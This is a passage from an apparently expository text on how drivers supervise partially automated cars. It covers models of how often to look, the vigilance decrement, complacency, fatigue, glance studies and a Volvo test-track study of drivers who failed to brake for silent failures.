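In Moray's version of the rule, the supervisor should look again when V − C/T is greatest, where T is the time since the last look, V is the remaining value of the information from that look, and C is the cost of a look. Suppose V starts at 10 and halves every four seconds, and C is 4. Then V − C/T is 4.4 after one second, 5.1 after two and 4.0 after four, and the best interval between looks is about 1.8 seconds. Doubling C lengthens the best interval to about 2.7 seconds.

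Looking can take money or effort, but Moray argues that its most interesting drawback is the chance of missing something elsewhere. For a Level 2 driver, a look at the screen is riskier at a merge than on an empty road, even though the eye movement is the same. Judging when to look again also takes attention, so keeping to a good schedule is a small extra task.

People depart from the best strategy, sometimes by looking too often. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and charged them for each reading. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between readings even when these were the better choice. This result may not apply to Level 2 drivers, because every reading in the experiment showed something new, whereas a driver who checks the car's decisions nearly always finds that they are fine.

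### A worked model of the monitoring interval

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. A driver looks up once every T seconds, and each look is brief and costs c in effort and interruption. The car makes errors that the driver must correct, at an average rate of λ per second. After an error the driver has w seconds to respond, and a later response costs L, the average harm from a crash or near miss. Because of loss of continuity, the driver needs time to re-orient after looking up, and needs more after a longer gap:

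r = r0 + kT

Here r0 is the time needed even after a very short gap, and k is the extra time for each second away.

The worst moment for an error is just after a look. The driver won't look again for T seconds and then needs r seconds to work out what is going on. To respond in time, the driver needs

T + r0 + kT ≤ w

so the longest interval at which no error is met late is

T* = (w − r0) / (1 + k)

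The driver had about seven seconds before the van on the slip road drew level, so setting w to 6 seconds leaves some room for braking. With r0 = 1.5 seconds and k = 0.5, T* is 4.5 / 1.5, or 3 seconds. An error just after a look would go unseen for 3 seconds, and re-orienting would take another 3.

Beyond T*, performance gets worse quickly. If errors are equally likely at any moment between looks, the share that the driver meets late is (1 + k)(1 − T*/T), up to a maximum of 100%. The last column below shows what would happen without loss of continuity, so that re-orienting always took 1.5 seconds:

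| Time between looks | Errors met late | Errors met late without loss of continuity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 4 seconds | 38% | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 60% | 10% |
| 6 seconds | 75% | 25% |
| 9 seconds | 100% | 50% |

A driver who looked up every five seconds would deal with nine in ten errors if they never lost track, but four in ten if they did.

T* also depends heavily on w. With 4.5 seconds to respond, T* falls to 2 seconds, and with 3 seconds it falls to 1. If w is no more than r0, T* is zero or negative and only continuous watching works, because a driver who looks away needs time to re-orient. Some errors leave this little time. For example, a car that veers three degrees off course at 110 km/h moves sideways at about 1.6 metres per second, so it crosses a lane line 90 centimetres away in just over half a second, which may be too fast even for a driver who is watching.

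So far the model has ignored the cost of looking. Looking every T* seconds costs c/T* per second and prevents late responses altogether. Never looking costs nothing in effort, but then the driver meets every error late, at an average cost of λL per second. Looking therefore pays only if

c < λLT*

Suppose each look costs 1p, so an hour of supervision with 1,200 looks costs £12, and a late response costs £50,000 on average. If the car makes one dangerous error every 100 hours, λLT* is about 42p, well above the cost of a look. If it makes one every 10,000 hours, λLT* is about 0.4p, and looking is no longer worth the cost. But each error is still as dangerous as before, and a driver who isn't looking is no better able to deal with it.

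Looking at an intermediate rate doesn't help either. A driver who stretched the interval from three seconds to six would look half as often but respond late to 75% of errors. In this model, however looks and late responses are weighted, the best choice is either to look every T* seconds or not to look at all.

This doesn't mean that people should stop supervising reliable cars. If late responses sometimes kill people, an average cost of £2 million may be more realistic than £50,000. λLT* is then 17p even at one error every 10,000 hours, well above the cost of a look. But drivers don't do this calculation. They feel the effort of looking on every trip and may never experience a late response. Some of the harm from a crash also falls on cyclists and people in other cars, who get no benefit from the driver's rest. A driver can therefore find it worthwhile to stop looking even when the expected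 harm to everyone outweighs the benefit of that rest.

### When the system seldom fails

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson report a result that seems to contradict this. In a simulated flight task, people steered an aircraft with a joystick, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges. Automation normally corrected faulty gauges, and the person had ten seconds to catch any fault it left. Of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, the more reliable version of the automation left two for the person, and the less reliable version left seven.

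The researchers had people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome and measured how performance changed with the rate of looking. They then calculated which combination of rates gave the best overall result. With both versions of the automation, the best intervals were about 4.3 seconds for the gauges, 1.5 seconds for the joystick task and 8.5 seconds for the fuel. The calculation assumes that people never look away from the screen, so Bagheri and Jamieson treat these intervals as a benchmark and don't expect anyone to achieve them.

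Reliability made no difference because the faults came at random and without warning. Catching every unpredictable fault requires looking just as often whether there are two or seven. The worked model gives the same result, since λ doesn't appear in the formula for T*.

In the model, reliability affects only whether looking is worth the effort, and the flight study largely excluded that question. Bagheri and Jamieson scored people on the percentage of faults they missed, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven. They also left out the tedium of what they call "looking for nothing", apart from the time it took from the other tasks. Their result shows that a more reliable system doesn't justify looking less often if the aim is to catch every failure, but not that people will find that aim worth the effort.

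In the experiment, 24 people each completed 12 blocks. Those whose automation was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less than the others and caught a smaller share of faults. Other researchers had treated such poor detection as evidence of complacency, meaning that people trust a system too much to check it properly. Bagheri and Jamieson doubted this because complacency should get worse with time, yet by the eighth block these people were watching about as efficiently as everyone else, although their detection of faults stayed poor.

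The argument for this caution comes from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who held that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying how often the person should have looked. Missing a failure doesn't prove it, because someone who looks at the best possible rate will still miss some. The driver in the model who looks up every three seconds will probably respond too late to an error that allows only two seconds, but isn't complacent by the model's standard. A driver who looks up every eight seconds is complacent even on a trip without errors.

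This point about evidence seems right, and it applies directly to crashes with Level 2 cars. A crash shows that supervision failed, but showing that the driver looked too seldom requires a record of where the driver was looking. The benchmark is harder to set for drivers than for a flight task with a fixed ten-second limit, because w varies from one error to the next and nobody knows it in advance.

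It is less clear that people look less often at the more reliable systems when they watch several at once. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, and spread their attention about equally across them. This could be a sensible strategy if the aim was to catch every failure, but the researchers interpret it as a sign that people formed a single impression of how far to trust the whole set. A driver might likewise judge the car as a whole and fail to notice that its steering is more dependable than its handling of merges.

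According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the person's attention. Even when a Level 2 car is steering, using a phone competes with supervising the car for the driver's attention, which makes neglect more likely.

Moray expected very rare events to cause the most trouble. People may come to treat a low probability as zero and, with practice, stop checking the source altogether. Learning theory predicts the same thing, because people tend to stop doing things that never bring a result. Moray suggested that a computer could track what a person had looked at and prompt them about anything they had neglected. The idea was speculative in 1980, but some cars now do something close to this with cameras.

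### How drivers time their glances

People driving by hand make this trade-off when they use a touchscreen or read a sign. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2021) cites an earlier model by Wierwille, in which drivers keep most glances away from the road to between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic.

Jokinen and colleagues built a simulated driver that had to stay in its lane while searching a screen for a target. While it looked at the screen, its estimate of the car's position became less certain. It learned how long to look away by trial and error, with penalties for leaving the lane and rewards for finding the target quickly. The researchers then compared it with 12 people who drove a simulator at 60 or 120 km/h while looking for a particular three-letter code on a small screen that showed six or nine codes.

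With more codes on the screen, both the people and the simulated driver looked away for longer at a time, and the car wandered more within its lane. The researchers' explanation is that moving the eyes and attention between road and screen takes time, so drivers get more done per switch by looking longer. At the higher speed, the extra codes lengthened glances less, presumably because drivers had less time to spare. The simulated driver's glances differed in length from the human ones by a third of a second on average, a fair match given that the researchers hadn't tuned the simulation to the human data.

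People also tend to prolong a glance until they reach a natural stopping point, such as the end of a search or a menu. Jokinen and colleagues describe work by Lee and Lee (2019) suggesting that drivers near such a point may fail to end the glance when they should.

These findings are worrying for Level 2 driving. In manual driving, the car starts to drift as soon as the driver stops steering accurately, so the driver soon has a reason to look back. A Level 2 car normally stays in its lane however long the driver looks away. This largely removes the growing uncertainty that limits a manual driver's glances away from the road, but the effort of switching between tasks and the wish to finish one remain. Drivers will therefore probably look away for longer, and they get no immediate sign that their glances are too long.

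Some evidence for this comes from ordinary driving. Morando and colleagues, in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), compared where Tesla owners looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. While it was on, they looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving. Part of the difference may come from when the owners chose to switch it off, since people often take over when the road begins to need more attention. Vasta and Biondi found a similar pattern in the experiments they pooled. Level 2 drivers looked more at the instrument panel, though some of those looks were probably checks on the system.

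The best-known figure for how long is too long to look away from the road comes from manual driving. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) analysed the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded ordinary trips for about a year. When drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total, the risk of a crash or near-crash was at least twice as high as in normal driving.

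The two-second figure is the total time drivers spent looking away in a window of about six seconds around the start of each event, though people often quote it as a limit on single glances. Two glances of 1.2 seconds with a short look up between them would exceed it. This fits with loss of continuity, since a very short look up may not be enough to catch up with the traffic. Most of the events were near-crashes, and drivers chose when to look away, so the figure is an association and doesn't show that danger begins at exactly two seconds.

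The finding also doesn't establish a safe interval for Level 2. The drivers in the study were steering for themselves, and their glances led to trouble in different ways, including drifting out of lane, which a Level 2 car usually prevents. With the values of r0 and k assumed above, looking up every two seconds is enough only for errors that allow at least 4.5 seconds to respond. The two-second figure doesn't show whether most Level 2 errors allow that long.

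### What the calculations leave out

People can see a good deal from the corner of the eye, though the worked model treats a driver as blind between looks. In a pilot test for the Delft study, with larger dials and clearer markings, one person did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. Peripheral vision is good at detecting movement, so a driver looking at the dashboard may notice a van swerving into the lane. It is much less likely to help with a stationary obstacle straight ahead or a car that fails to slow down.

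Warnings can also shorten the interval between looks. If the car sounds an alarm three seconds after the driver looks down, the driver looks up at once, even if they had planned to wait longer. Warnings only help with errors the car detects, and a Level 2 driver is there partly to catch the ones it doesn't.

Eisma's team interpret their results using the SEEV model, in which four things determine where people look: how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look at, how often they expect it to change, and how much it matters. An error without a warning doesn't stand out, and a driver of a reliable car doesn't expect it. Only its importance gives the driver a reason to look, which is a weak basis for checking regularly for hours.

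Fixed intervals are also unrealistic, as the Delft results show. A sensible driver might look away for slightly longer on an empty straight road than after seeing brake lights, but would keep watching before a merge. Good supervisors should do better than the model by adjusting in this way. But the adjustment works only if the last look gave a clue about what was coming, and the faults in the flight task came without one.

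The most serious omission is that people can look without understanding. In the model, every look reveals any error present. The Delft students' whole job was to watch six dials, yet they pressed the space bar within half a second of only about half the crossings, and of only 31% for the slowest dial. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target. Only 34% caught the miss. In the flight study too, people with reliable automation came to look at the gauges efficiently but still caught fewer faults.

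Part of the reason may be that a look has to be long enough. In Moray's description, people gather evidence while they look until they can decide or must guess because they need to look elsewhere. A glance up from a phone might be long enough to see a lorry ahead but too short to see that the car is braking too gently for how fast the gap is closing. That glance counts as a look in the model, even though the driver has learned almost nothing about the car's decisions.

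### Different rules at Level 2 and Level 3

A Level 2 driver still may not look up at the road only once every three seconds. Under UN rules, approval of these cars depends on the driver constantly monitoring both the road and the system. Someone who reads a phone between looks breaks that condition, even if they would have responded to every error in time. Short glances at the mirrors or the instrument panel are part of monitoring. Regulators also set limits on looking away, which the car enforces with a driver monitoring system.

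The stricter rule also makes practical sense because drivers never know which error will come next, so they have to be ready for one that allows only a second or two to respond. For those errors T* is close to zero, and the ideal is to watch almost all the time.

At Level 3 the user no longer has to keep to a monitoring interval and may stop watching altogether. The car has to detect when it needs help and issue a takeover request, so the user doesn't lose T seconds waiting for the next look. The user still has to re-orient, so the car has to give enough notice for someone who hasn't looked up for ten minutes, or an hour, to understand the traffic and act.

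The assumption that r grows steadily with T fails over such long gaps. With k = 0.5, a user would need five minutes to re-orient after ten minutes away, which is absurd. After some time the user has lost track of everything, and being away for longer makes little difference, so r must level off. Only experiments on takeover requests can show where it does. A Level 3 user who glances up from a film now and then might keep r lower, but this is optional, and a system that depended on it would require supervision that Level 3 is supposed to make unnecessary.

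## Staying alert through a long drive

A Level 2 driver must check the road and the car often enough in the third hour of a drive as well as in the first ten minutes. People become less alert over time, a decline psychologists have been measuring since the 1940s, but the calculations of monitoring intervals assume that alertness stays constant.

### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's ironies

In the Second World War, British radar operators searched their screens for submarines that seldom appeared, and they missed more of them as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face whose pointer moved one small step per second and occasionally took a double step. Men watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double step. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline in detection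 over time is called the vigilance decrement. McWilliams and Ward (2021) report in *Underload on the Road* that, in later experiments, most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes and performance then levelled off.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described a problem with automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the jobs that engineers can't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. So the person has to judge the work of a machine that engineers installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so the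 operator is out of practice when an unusually hard case requires them to step in. More reliable automation makes this worse because it gives the operator less practice.

The argument applies closely to Level 2 driving. But a motorway is more varied than a radar screen, and a driver can switch the automation off at any time, which a plant operator often can't. Researchers therefore needed to test whether drivers lose alertness in the same way.

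### Forty minutes of watching for hazards

For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had participants watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also described the job as demanding and distressing.

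The same team then varied how much drivers had to watch. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them students, travelled along a straight rural road in fog at 97 km/h while the car did all the steering and braking. Other cars were parked at junctions beside the road, and about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The automation could not detect these cars, so drivers had to press a button when they saw one. A parked car appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

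Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that detection of dangers fell between the first ten minutes and the last, by about 6% when cars were slow and predictable and by about 20% when they were fast and unpredictable. Most of the drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was close to 88%.

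Greenlee's drivers pressed the button less often both because they became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, and because they became more reluctant to press. The reluctance could be a side effect of the training, in which dangerous cars were nearly twice as common, so that drivers began by expecting too many, but that can't explain the loss of sensitivity.

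This is good evidence that supervisors become less alert, but a poor guide to how much less alert they become in a real car. Each parked car was visible for only a third of a second, so a driver who blinked at the wrong moment could miss it. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, used a more natural version of the task, with each car in view for 3.5 seconds. Their 28 participants supervised for an hour and still got almost 99% of their responses right, the same as when they steered by hand. Drivers who have several seconds to notice something can apparently be less alert and still notice it.

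Real errors are also much rarer than simulated ones. Greenlee's drivers met 8 or 16 dangerous cars every ten minutes. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis in which an automated car on public roads needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at motorway speed. Rarity normally makes detection worse, so the simulator probably overstates how well people detect errors on real roads. Cabrall and colleagues warned in 2016 that experiments on driving vigilance had little overlap with the classic laboratory decrement that researchers cite to explain them.

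Manual driving is monotonous too, so the decline is evidence against automation only if it is steeper than in manual driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, compared the two over 40 minutes. According to Scanlon and colleagues, drivers detected fewer hazards over time in both modes, but only with automation did they also get worse at telling hazards from harmless cars and raise more false alarms.

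### Evidence from real cars and from the brain

*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, reports the same difference on real roads. People drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, by hand and with Level 2 on, and responded to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Their performance declined in both modes, but more with automation. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attributed to differences between the cars' displays and controls.

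The Utah experiment of 2020, with cars from the same four makers, had found almost no difference in average response time between driving and supervising. The findings are compatible, because an average over a whole drive can hide a difference in how quickly people's responses slow as the drive goes on. In Scanlon's simulator, people supervising responded slightly faster than people driving for the first 20 minutes and then lost that advantage.

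Brain recordings suggest that some loss of attention comes much sooner. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 young adults complete six simulated drives of about five minutes each, half of them automated. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button whenever it was high-pitched. About a third of a second after such a tone, the brain produces a wave called the P3, which tends to be larger when a person gives the sound more attention. The wave was smaller during automated drives, even though participants found those drives less demanding and should have had attention to spare.

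The order of the drives was random, so accumulated tiredness is unlikely to explain why the wave was smaller with automation on. Tiredness had a separate effect, since the wave also shrank from the first drive to the last, whether the person or the car was steering. Despite the weaker brain response, people caught over 98% of the tones throughout and reacted just as fast with automation on, though the task was easy.

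Figalová and colleagues (2024) found something similar on a test track rather than in a simulator. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, 30 people used a prototype car in manual mode, at Level 2 and at Level 3, while hearing sounds they didn't have to respond to. Their brains responded most strongly to unexpected sounds during manual driving. They rated Level 3, but not Level 2, as less demanding than manual driving. A weaker response at Level 3 is harmless in itself, since the user is allowed to stop monitoring the road. At Level 2, supervising may have left less attention for the sounds, or people may have withdrawn attention from their surroundings, which would be worse. The recordings don't distinguish between these explanations.

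Scanlon's participants each spent one hour driving by hand at night and another supervising the automated system, with a short break between. Alpha brain waves, which weaken as a person engages with what they see, were stronger during the automated hour and grew stronger over the course of both hours. Participants' eyes were closed two to three times as much during the automated hour. Yet they rated their sleepiness nearly the same in both modes (4.7 and 4.3 out of 7, a difference that chance could explain). Drivers may judge their own sleepiness poorly in these conditions.

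Theta waves are harder to interpret. Scanlon's team found more of them with automation and took this as a sign of fatigue. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* reports more of them in people who were driving than in people watching a replay, and treats this as a sign of mental control. Watching a replay isn't supervision, so the two results need not conflict, but they make it hard to detect a tiring driver from theta waves alone.

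### Too much to do, or too little

Psychologists disagree about why vigilance fades. The *overload* explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than a person can recover it. The *underload* explanation is that there is so little to do that people get bored, their arousal drops and their minds wander.

The overload and underload explanations lead to opposite advice. If overload is right, drivers should lose attention faster when there is more to watch, and any extra task should speed the decline. If underload is right, a busier road should hold their attention better, and an occasional extra task should help.

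Greenlee's team took their 2019 results as support for overload. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came faster or from an unpredictable side, and they rated the work as highly demanding. But almost any theory is consistent with people doing worse at a harder task. Stronger evidence for overload would be a steeper decline in detection over the drive when the task was harder. The average decline was steeper, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

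Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested the two explanations against each other more directly. They showed 117 students a 45-minute video from a simulated Level 2 car. An oncoming vehicle passed every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and the students had to press the space bar when they saw one cross the centre line, which 68 did. A third of the students had only this task. Another third also heard eight simple general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The rest heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour.

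Across all participants, the share of hazards detected fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the watch to 93.8% in the last, and responses slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. People who answered general-knowledge questions missed 2.0% of the hazards, while those with no questions missed 5.5%. Questions about the road made no difference. Responses slowed in every group.

The overload account predicts that both kinds of question should do harm, and the underload account predicts that both should help, so neither fits the results well. Mishler and Chen conclude that both processes are at work. They argue that a question rouses a bored driver, but a question about the road also draws the eyes away from oncoming traffic, which cancels the benefit. This is plausible, particularly because the signs stood on the right and the hazards came from the opposite lane. But it is an explanation after the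 fact, and a benefit and a harm that cancel out look the same as no effect.

The findings disagree partly because the tasks differed. Greenlee's drivers inspected up to 30 cars a minute in fog and reported a heavy workload. Scanlon's drivers had a clearer view and fewer cars, and rated supervising as less work than steering. Real motorway driving with Level 2 on is probably closer to underload most of the time, with short periods of something like overload at merges and roadworks. A driver whose attention has drifted on an empty stretch is then poorly prepared for a busy one.

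It is also uncertain whether watching "uses up" attention, because nobody has found a resource in the brain that runs out. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that the brain's total energy use hardly changes between resting and working on a task, and that local blood flow changes by 5% or less. They suggest that long concentration may instead leave connections between brain cells overloaded until sleep restores them. They attribute boredom to a different process, in which the brain keeps comparing a task's effort with its reward and starts looking for something better to do when the reward falls. A driver who has checked the car a thousand times without finding an error has had very little reward for the effort.

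Their account predicts that rewards should help, and Chong and Baldwin cite some supporting experiments. Massar and colleagues found that people kept up a vigilance task better when they were paid by performance. Bier and colleagues found that people driving manually stayed fresher when the car turned good driving into a game. It is less clear what a car should reward at Level 2, because a driver who is supervising well mostly appears to be just sitting still.

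### Fatigue, sleepiness and complacency

A driver who misses a hazard after an hour may be bored, sleepy or too trusting of the system. Writers on automation often fail to distinguish these states. The vigilance decrement is a decline in performance over time, while the other conditions in the table are possible reasons for poor supervision.

| Condition | What it is | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
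| Vigilance decrement | Detection gets worse with time on watch | More misses and slower responses than at the start |
| Passive fatigue | Weariness from having too little to do | Wandering thoughts, shrinking pupils, loss of interest |
| Active fatigue | Weariness from sustained effort | Strain and mistakes after long, demanding driving |
| Sleepiness | A need for sleep, from long waking or the time of day | Drooping eyelids, nodding, brief sleeps |
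| Complacency | Too much trust in the car to check it properly | Few checks, possibly from the first minute, by someone wide awake |

In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, Körber and colleagues tried to isolate passive fatigue by having 20 people supervise a simulated car on a motorway for about 42 minutes. Their pupils narrowed steadily and they reported more mind-wandering by the end, but their reactions to a sound task only tended to slow. Passive fatigue can evidently be well under way before it much affects performance on a simple test.

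Bored drivers sometimes look around at the scenery. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, put billboards with well-known logos beside a simulated highway and later gave 27 people a surprise memory test. Participants had looked at more of the billboards, and recognised more of them, when the car was driving than when they drove manually. The researchers suspect that this harms supervision, though the experiment didn't include any errors for people to catch.

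Drivers can't overcome sleepiness by willpower. Having more to do may revive a driver who is bored, but one who has been awake for 20 hours needs sleep. Supervising the car for a long time can bring out sleepiness that was already there, which may be what happened to the Tesla driver who fell asleep for a few seconds on the highway.

Complacency differs from all of these because it has nothing to do with being tired. DeLucia offered it as one possible reason for the missed hazards, according to Rice University, but it doesn't fit her own experiment very well. The researchers had told participants that the car could not detect the dangerous vehicles, and had taken away their phones and watches. The participants therefore had little reason to be complacent, yet their performance still declined. This suggests that warning drivers not to trust the car is unlikely to solve the problem.

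Sleepiness and complacency need different remedies. Coffee can help a sleepy driver but not a complacent one, who may benefit more from learning the limits of the car's cameras.

### After weeks of ownership

Most of this evidence comes from people's first hour with a system. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward list, 18 relied on simulators, and none kept people driving for more than 60 minutes. Owners use these cars for years, and the problems that arise over that time are mainly complacency and distraction. Researchers study these by fitting cameras to cars and recording people's everyday driving.

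Reagan and colleagues (2021), working for the US insurers' safety institute, lent cars to 20 people for four weeks. Ten of them drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. Those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. These signs included handling a phone and taking both hands off the wheel. The rise in system warnings among the Utah commuters is consistent with this finding. However, ten drivers is a very small sample, and a person with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

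In a 2019 report for the AAA Foundation, Dunn and colleagues analysed two sets of recordings. In one, drivers who owned their cars were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the automation on as with it off. In the other, drivers who had borrowed a car for a few weeks were, if anything, more distracted with it off.

Studies of where drivers look mostly agree with the result for owners. Jalal Eddine and colleagues summarise two. Noble and colleagues found that drivers looked away from the road more often, and for more of the time, with automation on. In Morando's study, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% of the time with the system on.

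Experience explains some of the disagreement. People driving a borrowed car don't yet know what it will do, so they watch it closely. Owners who have gone several months without a scare no longer expect one. On this reading, the borrowers in Dunn's study would have become more like the owners if they had kept the cars, and the rise over four weeks in Reagan's study is the beginning of that change.

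The other complication is that drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they tend to choose long, quiet stretches of motorway. People look away more on quiet roads even when they drive by hand. Comparing all driving with the system on to all driving with it off therefore partly compares motorways with city streets. Some drivers may also switch the system on because they want to answer a message, in which case the distraction led them to use the automation. Both habits make Level 2 look more distracting than it is. A fair test would compare the same person on the same kind of road, in similar traffic, with the system on and off.

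Even with these allowances, a real increase in distraction among experienced users seems more likely than not. Reagan's drivers became more distracted over time while using the same system in the same cars, and their choice of roads can't easily explain this unless it changed too. The size of the increase is much less certain, and a figure such as "twice as likely" shouldn't be applied to other cars, particularly ones that enforce attention more strictly.

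### What drivers and designers can do

Rest has the oldest supporting evidence. Mackworth found that men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. Greenlee's team also suggest enforced rest breaks. British road-safety advice is to stop for 15 minutes every two hours. This makes sense for ordinary tiredness but is late for maintaining vigilance, since most of the decline in these experiments happened within the first half-hour. However, few drivers will stop every 30 minutes.

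Drivers could instead drive by hand for a while. Bainbridge proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift to preserve their skills, and a motorist can do the same by pressing a button. This may also help alertness. In the 2017 experiment, manual and automated drives came in random order, and the brain's response to the tones was stronger on average in the manual drives. That would be consistent with attention returning within minutes of taking the wheel, but the researchers didn't look separately at manual drives that followed automated ones. But Scanlon's participants showed more signs of fatigue as their hour of manual driving went on, and their average distance from the middle of the lane grew from 53 to 62 centimetres. No result here shows that driving by hand for a while makes someone a better supervisor afterwards, which is the assumption behind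 the advice.

Advice on when to use the system depends on why vigilance declines. Greenlee's team, who favour overload as the explanation, suggest limiting automation to places where watching is manageable, which would mean quiet, simple roads. If boredom is the main problem, supervisors fade fastest on those roads, and a driver would do better to steer on the dull stretches. But Level 2 cars are most likely to go wrong on complicated roads, so using the system there to stay awake would be unwise. A reasonable compromise is to use it on simple roads, in short spells, and not at all when already sleepy.

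Small tasks can help with boredom. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, eight trivial questions in 45 minutes reduced misses, and they cite an older experiment in which lorry drivers in a simulator did better with a brief voice task every 15 minutes. The useful tasks are short, infrequent and spoken. Tasks that are continuous, visual or demanding on memory tend to do harm, and phone use in manual driving leads to more collisions and missed hazards. Adding occasional spoken questions to a car would be cheap, but owners might not put up with them for a year, or the questions might stop rousing them.

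Spoken traffic messages might also help keep the driver alert while giving useful information. Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024), in *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, had 39 people drive for about 90 minutes in a simulated Level 1 car, which controlled its own speed while they steered. Signs above the motorway showed messages, and participants had to take full control if a message required a lane change. With text alone, they responded correctly an average of 67 metres before the sign. When the car also read the message aloud, they did so 158 metres before it and made fewer mistakes.

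Most of that gain in distance came from timing, because the voice started 250 metres before the sign, when nobody could yet read the text. People who heard it got the information earlier, which is useful, but that doesn't mean they were more alert.

The researchers tested alertness separately, by timing how quickly people braked when the car in front braked. People reacted no faster in the drive with spoken messages than in the drive without. Those who heard the messages in their first drive reacted faster in both drives than those who heard them in their second (1.8 seconds against 2.15), which Pi-Ruano and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect of the messages. But this comparison is between different people, and the two groups already differed in how prone they were to mind-wandering. The evidence supports reading signs aloud as a way to inform drivers, but only weakly supports it as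 a way to keep them awake.

A Level 3 user, unlike a Level 2 driver, is allowed to read or watch a film. Mishler and Chen cite a 2015 experiment by Miller and colleagues in which people who did these things showed fewer signs of drowsiness than people who only supervised the car. An absorbing film may therefore keep a user awake better than watching an empty road for an hour, although the user still has to stop watching when the car signals a takeover.

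## Stepping in when a Level 2 car errs without warning

A driver who is watching the road can still respond too late when a Level 2 car makes a mistake. For example, the driver sees a stationary lorry ahead but waits for the car to brake, because it has braked for traffic hundreds of times before. If the car hasn't detected the lorry, this is a silent failure, an error without warning. The only sign is that the car doesn't slow down when it normally would, and by the time the driver is sure of that, much of the time for braking has gone.

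### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested on a track whether drivers would step in when a car erred without warning. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 people supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes and then met an obstacle. Of the 76 people in the second and third experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

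The car was a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg. It seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was in control. It followed another car at a constant gap and up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic on the road. After half an hour the road came over a crest, and the participant could see a stationary obstacle, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, in the lane about 206 metres (11 seconds) ahead. The car in front soon hid the obstacle again, then swerved out of the lane when it was about 60 metres (three seconds) away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

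The researchers had told all 76 people to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and that they might have to deal with objects in the lane. Sixteen received written instructions and 60 received classroom training. Anyone who looked away for long, or often, got a message on the instrument panel, and stronger messages if they ignored it. Thirty people also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds with their hands off and a sound after ten.

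The reminders did keep people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but they didn't prevent the crashes. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the recordings of the 76 drivers. Their counts show who crashed:

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
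| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust in the car | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

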